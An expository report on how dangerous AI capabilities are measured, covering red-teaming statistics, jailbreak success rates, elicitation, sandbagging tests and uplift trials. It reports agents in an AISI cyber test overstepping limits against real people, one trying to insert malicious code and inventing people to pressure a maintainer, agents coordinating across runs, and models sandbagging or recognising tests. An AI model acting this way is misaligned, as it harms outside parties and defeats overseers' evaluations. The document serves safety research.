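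They also point out that saturation is good news when a benchmark is valid, because it means that models have mastered the task. On a valid test of a dangerous ability, saturation would be a warning. A developer that wants to dismiss a high score therefore has to explain why the real task is harder than the test, not just point out that the test is saturated. Anthropic gave two reasons for setting aside its influence-campaign result, and only one of them, that the targets were simulated, is such an explanation.

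Test-makers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which models then fail. These failures look reassuring, but a model could fail the new questions and still be dangerous, because they may be harder than anything an attacker would need to solve.

### Red-teaming as a search

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of a model's behaviour, whereas red-teamers search for the worst case. Bengio and colleagues say the advantage of red-teaming is that a team can design tests for the particular system and look for failures nobody had listed beforehand.

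Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the results. In the harvester case, mechanics would recognise a dangerous instruction that programmers might take for good advice. In an afternoon, a team might try a dozen disguises for the same question, but with a month it could work out which kinds of disguise succeed. If the manufacturer asked the team to test only advice about the hydraulics, the team might never ask about the switch that stops the blades. A team limited to the public chat window has to get past every filter before it learns anything about the model underneath.

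Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results, and that published guidelines try to address some of the problems. The difficulty is mostly with clean results, where the red team finds no successful attack. Anyone with the transcript and the same model can retry a successful attack, but reproducing a clean result requires repeating the whole search with a comparable team. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that system cards usually describe such exercises too briefly for anyone to repeat them. The model may also change before someone tries. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores on its test of refusals vary from day to day, which suggests that developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

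Evaluators often reduce red-team exercises to attack success rates and compare the rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can be badly misleading for jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established one. But they tried their own jailbreak 392 times on each request and the established one only once. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

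Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, and the model complied with 83% of them at least once. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

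Graders also make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. For the first model, the grader might catch 76% of the real successes and wrongly flag 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate would be 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. For the second, it might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, so the measured rate would be 60%. The second model would look considerably less safe, though only the grading differs.

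None of this affects the use of red-teaming to find examples of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt it, because one real successful attack shows that a failure is possible, whatever the rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues object that even successful red-team exercises tend to stop once the model has produced something harmful, without testing whether a person could use it. The reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with a search engine. A red team may extract a complete guide to opening a pressurised hydraulic line, but if the same guide is on the manufacturer's website, the model has added nothing.

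Whether an evaluation needs a comparison with people working without the model depends on the claim being tested. If a developer claims that its safeguards block certain instructions, one leaked set of those instructions is enough to refute it. A claim about how much danger the model adds does require the comparison. Anthropic's expert ratings include only a rough one, because the experts estimate what people could do without the model and nobody tests those estimates.

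### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the manufacturer sends its model 300 different requests for hydraulic repair instructions, and the model refuses them all. Let p be the chance that a request of this kind gets the instructions, and suppose that the requests are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is the term that the pass@k formula subtracts from 1:

P(clean result) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

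If p is 1%, the probability of a clean result from 300 requests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If p is 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 99.7%, so the test hardly helps to distinguish a model with that rate from one with a rate of zero, which would always pass.

| True rate of harm | 300 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 100,000 trials |
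|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

*The chance that a model passes every trial, by its true rate of harm.*

Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives an approximation called the rule of three. After n clean trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials give a bound of about 1%. This bound is useful, but it may be far too high for a severe harm. Even a rate far below that bound, such as 1 in 100,000, would produce about ten sets of instructions if people sent a million such requests.

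Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to work out in advance which claims a test could support. She compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable rate p and an acceptable rate rp, and usually sets r to one half because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

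With 300 trials and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.22. Someone who began with even odds would end with odds of about 2 to 9 for the 1% rate. This shift is much smaller than the 5% figure suggests, because a model with a 0.5% rate probably would not have passed either.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could shift these odds within a fixed budget. For a set of prompts written in advance, no result favours safety more than a clean one, so the ceiling in that direction is the value of Λ for the largest number of trials the evaluators can afford. Sorting or rescoring the same results afterwards cannot raise it. To push Λ down to some target τ, they need roughly

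n ≈ ln(1/τ) / [p(1 − r)].

The number of trials needed therefore grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. Kaur sets the target according to how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has good figures for how rarely models help with weapons of mass destruction, so Kaur does not claim that the rate is this low. If it is, she thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks for this harm and rely on other evidence.

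Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, pointing out that above a certain suspected failure rate, a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much (measured in bits). This is less striking than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure therefore also suggests that the true rate is lower, though less strongly than a clean result does. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, one reproducible failure proves that it can, and no clean result is nearly as conclusive.

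### Counting trials properly

Kaur extends the formula to red teams that adapt as they go. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model that really is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A team that would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones cuts the odds ninefold with a single failed campaign. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would break 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds only by a third. If it would break 90% of both, its failure is no evidence at all. (Kaur made these figures up to show how the formula behaves.)

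This measures how much the skill, hours and access behind a search matter. Suppose that a team never succeeds against an acceptable model, so that q₀ is zero. If it would break nine in ten dangerous models, its failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous tenfold. Failure by a team that would break only one in ten cuts those odds by 10%, yet both teams would report in a system card that experts tried and found nothing.

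Developers could estimate q₁ by having the red team test a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the red team succeeds against them. Even a good estimate of q₁ would be too high if the target model, unlike the reference model, underperforms when it detects a test. Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate.

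The formula also depends on what counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would need a different person, or at least a fresh start. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

Fixed benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. Test-makers often write many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the formula raises the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes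 every prompt from 0.5% to about 21%, though Kaur treats this calculation as only a rough approximation.

Reports need to state whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad responses, which is what users would encounter.

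Kaur then compared eight public test suites with her boundary. If the harm rate is 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, and seven of the eight have at least that many. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite needs 2,995, but the largest has 2,100. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Reliably detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's rate of 1% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight suites has.

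These figures describe only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates and ran no models through the tests. Of the eight suites, XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Her results are best read as limits on what tests of 250 to 2,100 items could show under good conditions.

Even a very large suite measures the rate of harm only on prompts like its own. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. Presumably almost none of those users were attackers, so this doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks the field needs such a collection more than it needs bigger benchmarks.

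### Turning attacks into a benchmark

Some evaluators combine the two methods by collecting red-teamers' attacks and trying the same ones on every model. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. It draws on the attacks to build private benchmarks and publishes the scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Using the same attacks makes comparisons fairer, because no model faces a more talented team than another, but red-teamers can no longer adapt their attacks to each model. A low score shows that a model resists the kinds of attack that worked in the competitions, but a new kind might still succeed.

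The main figure on the tracker's biological and chemical benchmarks is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% on the biological benchmark and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2%. These scores don't show how well the safeguards withstand repeated attempts. If every attempt were an independent draw at those rates, 100 attempts would break Astra about 95% of the time and Neon more than 99% of the time, so the gap between the models would hardly matter. The same scores could also arise if a small share of attacks worked every time and the rest never did. Repeating a failed attack would then be useless, and an attacker would need to find a different one that works.

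Gray Swan's November 2026 competition suggests that attempts to break a model are not independent. In 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per person, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If everyone had sent the average number, with an independent 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some participants probably gave up after a few messages, and the successful ones may have used the same trick repeatedly, so the totals don't separate skill from persistence. Either way, the rate per message is a poor guide to any particular attacker's chance of success.

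The average also depends on who enters and what they attack. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, from a competition it ran with the British AI Security Institute. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% does not show that models have become safer, because the models, the targets and probably many of the contestants were different.

Models that resist single-message attacks about equally well can differ more in longer conversations. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When the attack could continue over several turns, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%.

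The research organisation FAR.AI chose a measure that better reflects a persistent attacker. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When a threat model specifies the attacker's budget, a cost is easier to compare with it than a percentage is. But the estimate is based only on the attacks FAR.AI tried, so it is an upper bound on what a cleverer attacker would have to spend.

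## Elicitation studies: how effort changes the measured capability

An attacker who spends more on a model can get more out of it, and so can an evaluator. A capability score therefore belongs to the model together with its prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and any further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that evaluators measured and the best the model could have reached:

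elicitation gap = best achievable score − measured score.

Evaluators can't directly measure the gap between a model's measured score and its best achievable score, because they can't observe the best achievable score. But if a better set-up raises the score, the original gap was at least as large as the increase. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, which solved 33% of a set of real programming problems called SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would have underestimated the best achievable score by at least 29 percentage points.

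### Prompts, tools and computing budget

Evaluators usually begin with the prompt because it takes the least effort to change. Anthropic, for example, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. It ran an automated search for the instructions that worked best, tried every prompt on every model, and reported each model's highest score. This prevents a model from looking harmless because of a poor prompt, but it probably also inflates the scores a little, since the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. Letting the model reason longer made almost no difference on this test.

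An agent also needs a scaffold, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Propensity may depend less on the scaffold than capability does. The same paper cites work by Gringras on six frontier models, which found that the scaffold had only small effects on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

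Tools help little when a model already does well without them. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them on 49 problems drawn from recent mathematics papers. Running several copies of a model together can save time, which would matter most to an attacker in a hurry. When Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to rebuild existing programs, a team of five agents reached a given score about twice as fast as a single agent, though at a higher cost.

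The best recent evidence on computing budgets comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.) The models could also submit more than one answer and summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room.

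| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
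| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in programming are unsurprising because evaluators already use large budgets there. But on HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from a budget about 600 times larger. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

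McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data on 71 hacking exercises. All ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even that budget was too small to measure their full capability.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later models' scores mostly kept rising. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. Quick checks like Google's, which evaluators use to decide whether a new model needs a full assessment, could underestimate new models in this way.

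More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code changes are fit to merge into a project, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more of the problems but sometimes edited files outside the task, which the grader counts as failure. The lower score at high effort is therefore a misleading measure of whether the model can solve the problems. Evaluators can guard against this by testing several effort levels and checking why the score changes.

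### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 95% chance in 149. A test that allowed only one attempt would almost always record a failure on this task, even though a patient attacker would probably get it done.

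The formula needs a value of p for each task, because an average can mislead, as it can with Gray Swan's attack rates. Suppose a model averages a 2% success rate across 100 tasks and gets 50 attempts at each. It should solve about 64 tasks at least once if its chance is 2% on every task, but only two if it always solves those two and never solves the rest. Real results can lean towards the second pattern. On a benchmark of 70 scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found that each model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two-thirds of the tasks.

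An attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked, and a program can do the checking. If each answer takes weeks of laboratory work to check, 50 answers are much less useful. With a 2% chance that any one answer is right, an attacker who can check only three, and can't tell which are promising, has about a 6% chance of finding a right one (1 − 0.98³).

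A rough check can help a lot. Suppose that a knowledgeable friend approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then

P(right, given approval) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%.

The attacker would now need to test about six approved answers for each correct one, instead of 50 unsorted ones. Even so, failures may be a problem for the attacker, because a company might notice 49 failed break-ins before the fiftieth worked.

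McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to know whether it has succeeded. After each submission, they either told the model whether its answer was right or only acknowledged receiving it. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded. Models can run code on both of these tests, so they may have been able to check much of their own work.

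The 9.3-point figure overstates the result for a user who has to choose one answer, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it, but on SWE-Bench Pro they kept their correct answers and solve rates did not fall. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the best submission, which would give attackers a cheap but imperfect way to check answers.

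Evaluators should report success over many attempts when an attacker could easily check the results, and over a few attempts when checking is slow or dangerous. For example, a harvester owner with 50 suggested repairs can't take the machine apart to test each one.

### One model, two scores

Safeguards are part of the set-up too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap equals between three and four of the benchmark's 66 tasks.

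Anthropic averaged 990 trials of Fable 5.1 and 660 of Mythos 5.1, and estimated the standard error of each score at 1.6 to 2 points. The gap between their scores is therefore about two standard errors of the difference. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so the scores alone are only moderate evidence of a difference.

Anthropic, however, attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a launch-page footnote quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Terminal-Bench 4.0 concentrates on scientific and engineering work such as physics simulation and formal proofs, so the safeguards seem to have interrupted legitimate work.

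Fable 5.1's safeguards can end a conversation or hand it to a less capable model, so a score for Fable 5.1 may include another model's work. Such a score is appropriate for a claim about what the public can get from the product. To support a claim that the underlying model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators have to test it without the safeguards, because an attacker might get past them or steal the weights. Scores with and without safeguards would presumably differ by much more than five points on dangerous tasks, where the safeguards are supposed to activate.

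### Hidden abilities and further training

Evaluators who use better prompts and more attempts assume that the model is trying. It may instead be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability when tested. Sandbagging is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Such a model could fail a dangerous task in the laboratory and complete it for a real user.

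Sandbagging threatens every method that relies on the model's behaviour. A sandbagging model could get a low benchmark score, give a red team harmless answers, or give the volunteers in an uplift trial worse advice than it would give a real attacker. Fifty attempts won't help if the model holds back on all of them, because the attempts are not independent. The formula would use the model's success rate under test, but its success rate in use is what matters.

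In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied the problem by training "password-locked" models, which performed well when a prompt contained a password and imitated a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models. Prompting did not reliably bring out the underperforming models' full ability, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

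Those false alarms matter less if the aim is to measure capability. Evaluators need to know what the model can do, and the score after training is the better estimate whether the model was hiding the ability or merely using it badly. A single demonstration is also unlikely to have taught a model a difficult skill from scratch. (With thousands of examples, evaluators would have more reason to wonder whether they were uncovering an ability or creating it.)

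It is less clear that the method would work on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself. The red team added the behaviour through further training, which may also make it unusually easy to train away. Evaluators also need a correct demonstration, which they may not have for the tasks that worry them most, such as inventing something no expert has yet made.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos 5.1 by sampling 500 transcripts from automated biology tests of the helpful-only version and 300 from cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. A grader model scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Open sandbagging is therefore unlikely to have affected many of the results, but this check provides little evidence about whether a model underperformed without leaving any sign in the transcript.

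Some of Anthropic's evidence makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Its researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had flagged from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test. In other cases, the model appeared to regard its environment as fake and took a forbidden action anyway. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

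### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can try to match a realistic attacker or find the upper limit of what a model can do. To match an attacker, they need a threat model that specifies a budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of computing budgets instead of at a single one. One study can then serve several threat models, because the low end of the range shows what someone with little money could do and the high end is informative about well-resourced groups.

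But attackers may be able to do more than their own budgets suggest. If one person spends months building a good scaffold and publishes it, others can use it for free. Elicitation methods also improve after a model is released, so a developer that publishes its model's weights, and cannot take them back, has more reason to aim for the upper limit of the model's capability when testing.

Evaluators cannot be sure they have found that limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and present their results as a lower bound. A flattening curve shows only that more of the same effort has stopped helping. On a long simulated cyberattack, two models' performance levelled off within the budget, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to lack the necessary ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

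The right amount of effort also depends on what evaluators want to conclude. To rule out a danger, they should give the model more help than an attacker is likely to have, such as telling it when an answer is right. If the model still fails, the result is reassuring. To confirm a danger, they need to show that the model can succeed with only the resources an attacker would have. Even then, many attackers would do worse, because people often fail to get the best from a model.

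Developers can put less effort into elicitation for weaker models if they leave a margin between the measured score and the worrying level. If that level is 80%, a 30-point elicitation gap would not change the conclusion for a model that scores 5% with a simple set-up, but it would for one that scores 60%. The margin has to allow for the gaps that better set-ups have revealed in the past. Evaluators should fix it before testing, because their choice of elicitation settings can change the result.

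### When realistic tests became unsafe

AISI tests cyber abilities in simulated computer networks, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it was comparing two of these networks, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common among evaluators and follow from trying to elicit the most a model can do.

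In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

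The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits, though agents also exceeded them in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be certain when the agent recognised that its actions were real and when it treated them as part of a fictional test, so it is hard to infer from these runs what the model would do elsewhere.

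The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A success rate calculated from such runs would partly reflect how much the agents had helped one another.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations. Its evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

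At least one such accident came from a setup error rather than from the test's realism. OpenAI described a test by another evaluator, Irregular, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website. Irregular could prevent a repeat without making its test less realistic, because it had never meant to provide internet access.

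AISI faces a harder trade-off. An agent restricted to approved sites may fail because it cannot download a tool that any attacker could get. AISI can install tools in advance, but only those its staff think of. Real attackers also deceive people, and evaluators cannot let an agent try that on strangers. Testing on simulated people is safer, but then a high score is open to the objection Anthropic raised about its influence-campaign test, and a low score may mean only that the agent recognised the simulation.

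## Uplift trials: measuring what people can do with the model

Each participant in an uplift trial has two possible results on the task: Y₁ if they get the model, and Y₀ if they get other resources. The uplift is the average difference between the two:

uplift = E[Y₁ − Y₀].

Nobody can observe both results for one person, because a beginner who has repaired a harvester is no longer a beginner. Evaluators therefore assign participants to two groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average, and compare the groups' success rates. In the harvester trial, 15 of 50 beginners succeeded with the model and 10 of 50 without it. The standard error of that 10-point difference is

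√(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.086,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points.

This is the effect of having the model available. If some people ignore the model, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it. If 10 of the 50 never opened it, and having it made no difference to them, the average effect on the other 40 was 10/0.8 = 12.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, treats the effect of availability as the main result and the effect of use as a check. For a claim about misuse, the effect of use may matter more, since an attacker who has decided to rely on a model will presumably open it.

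### Participants and conditions

The same model can produce a large uplift in one trial and none in another. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so evaluators use students or professionals, whose motives are different. Cost also limits the choice of participants. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

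The control group affects the measured uplift as much as the group with the model does. Some studies give the control group basic internet search, and others give it access to human experts or other software. If the harvester manufacturer let its control group phone a retired mechanic, and 14 of the 50 succeeded instead of 10, the uplift would fall from 10 percentage points to 2, even though the model was the same.

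Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about them. Righetti reported for METR (2026) that 40% of participants in the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners never sent the models an image, though photographs might have helped them troubleshoot. He concludes that a trial measures the model's ability and the users' skill together. This is a problem for release decisions because users will keep getting better at using a model after its release. Training participants first brings the trial closer to those later conditions.

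An attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. A volunteer on a flat fee may give up after one frustrating afternoon, whereas an attacker might come back the next day. The time limit can also distort the result. If it is too short, nobody in either group finishes, and if it is long enough for the control group to catch up, the trial misses the fact that the model made people faster.

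Trials also usually test a single route to the goal. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Another complained that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they were planning something or taking a multiple-choice exam.

The guidelines include a template that requires evaluators to state such details. For the harvester trial, it would read roughly as follows, and any broader claim would need more evidence: among people with no mechanical training, access to this model over one weekend raised the share who finished the repair by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% interval −7 to +27) compared with manuals and a search engine.

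### Differences and ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful capability uplift as a ratio instead of a difference:

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it).

In the harvester trial, U = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. They recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people contributed anything beyond passing on its output. They also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the AI by the better of two results, that of people alone and that of the AI alone.

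A ratio makes a large relative change in a rare event easier to notice. A rise from 1% to 5% is only four points, but it means five times as many successful attackers. But U doesn't show the absolute numbers, so going from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both give U = 2.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the ratio allows comparisons between studies that score performance differently. The ratio works less well for points on a marking scheme than for success rates. Suppose people score 10 points without the model and 20 with it, so U = 2. If the test-makers add 20 points of easy questions that everyone gets right, the scores become 30 and 40, and U drops to 1.33. A ratio of success rates also has a ceiling. If 20% of people succeed unaided, U cannot exceed 5, even if everyone succeeds with the model.

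When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the true unaided success rate is zero, but a small trial cannot establish that. By the rule of three, no successes among 50 controls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If one person with the model then succeeds, the measured U is infinite, but even if the model were useless, a single success would fall in the model group half the time.

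### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that 5% of beginners can do a dangerous task unaided and that the model raises this to 10%. Evaluators want 80% power and will use a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that they accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

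n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The trial therefore needs about 860 people, compared with a median of 110 in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. The required number falls quickly as the effect grows, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

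| Success without and with the model | U | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 2 | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 15% | 3 | 140 | 230 |
| 5% and 25% | 5 | 45 | 75 |
| 20% and 30% | 1.5 | 290 | 480 |

The harvester trial, with 50 people per group, had only about a 21% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%.

A null result from a small trial is weak evidence that a model doesn't help. Suppose that 2 of 50 people succeed without the model and 4 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +13 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with a model that doesn't help and with one that quadruples the success rate.

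Published uplift studies have often been smaller still. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, only five of them with a sample size. None of the five found a significant effect. One of them, an Anthropic study of acquiring a virus, had eight people per condition. If a trial of that size recorded only success or failure, and nobody in the control group succeeded, at least five of the eight people with the model would have to succeed for a standard exact test to find a significant difference.

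To rule out a danger, evaluators need to show that the uplift is below a limit they set beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if all plausible effects fall within such limits. Suppose the model adds nothing to a 5% success rate, and evaluators want to exclude a rise of five percentage points or more. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, they need about 235 people per group. They would need more if the model helped even slightly.

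The two frameworks are designed to avoid different mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power at the usual 5% significance level, and only lenient corrections for testing several outcomes, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims that AI has an effect, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. With 430 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% is 80% at the usual threshold and about 50% at the stricter one.

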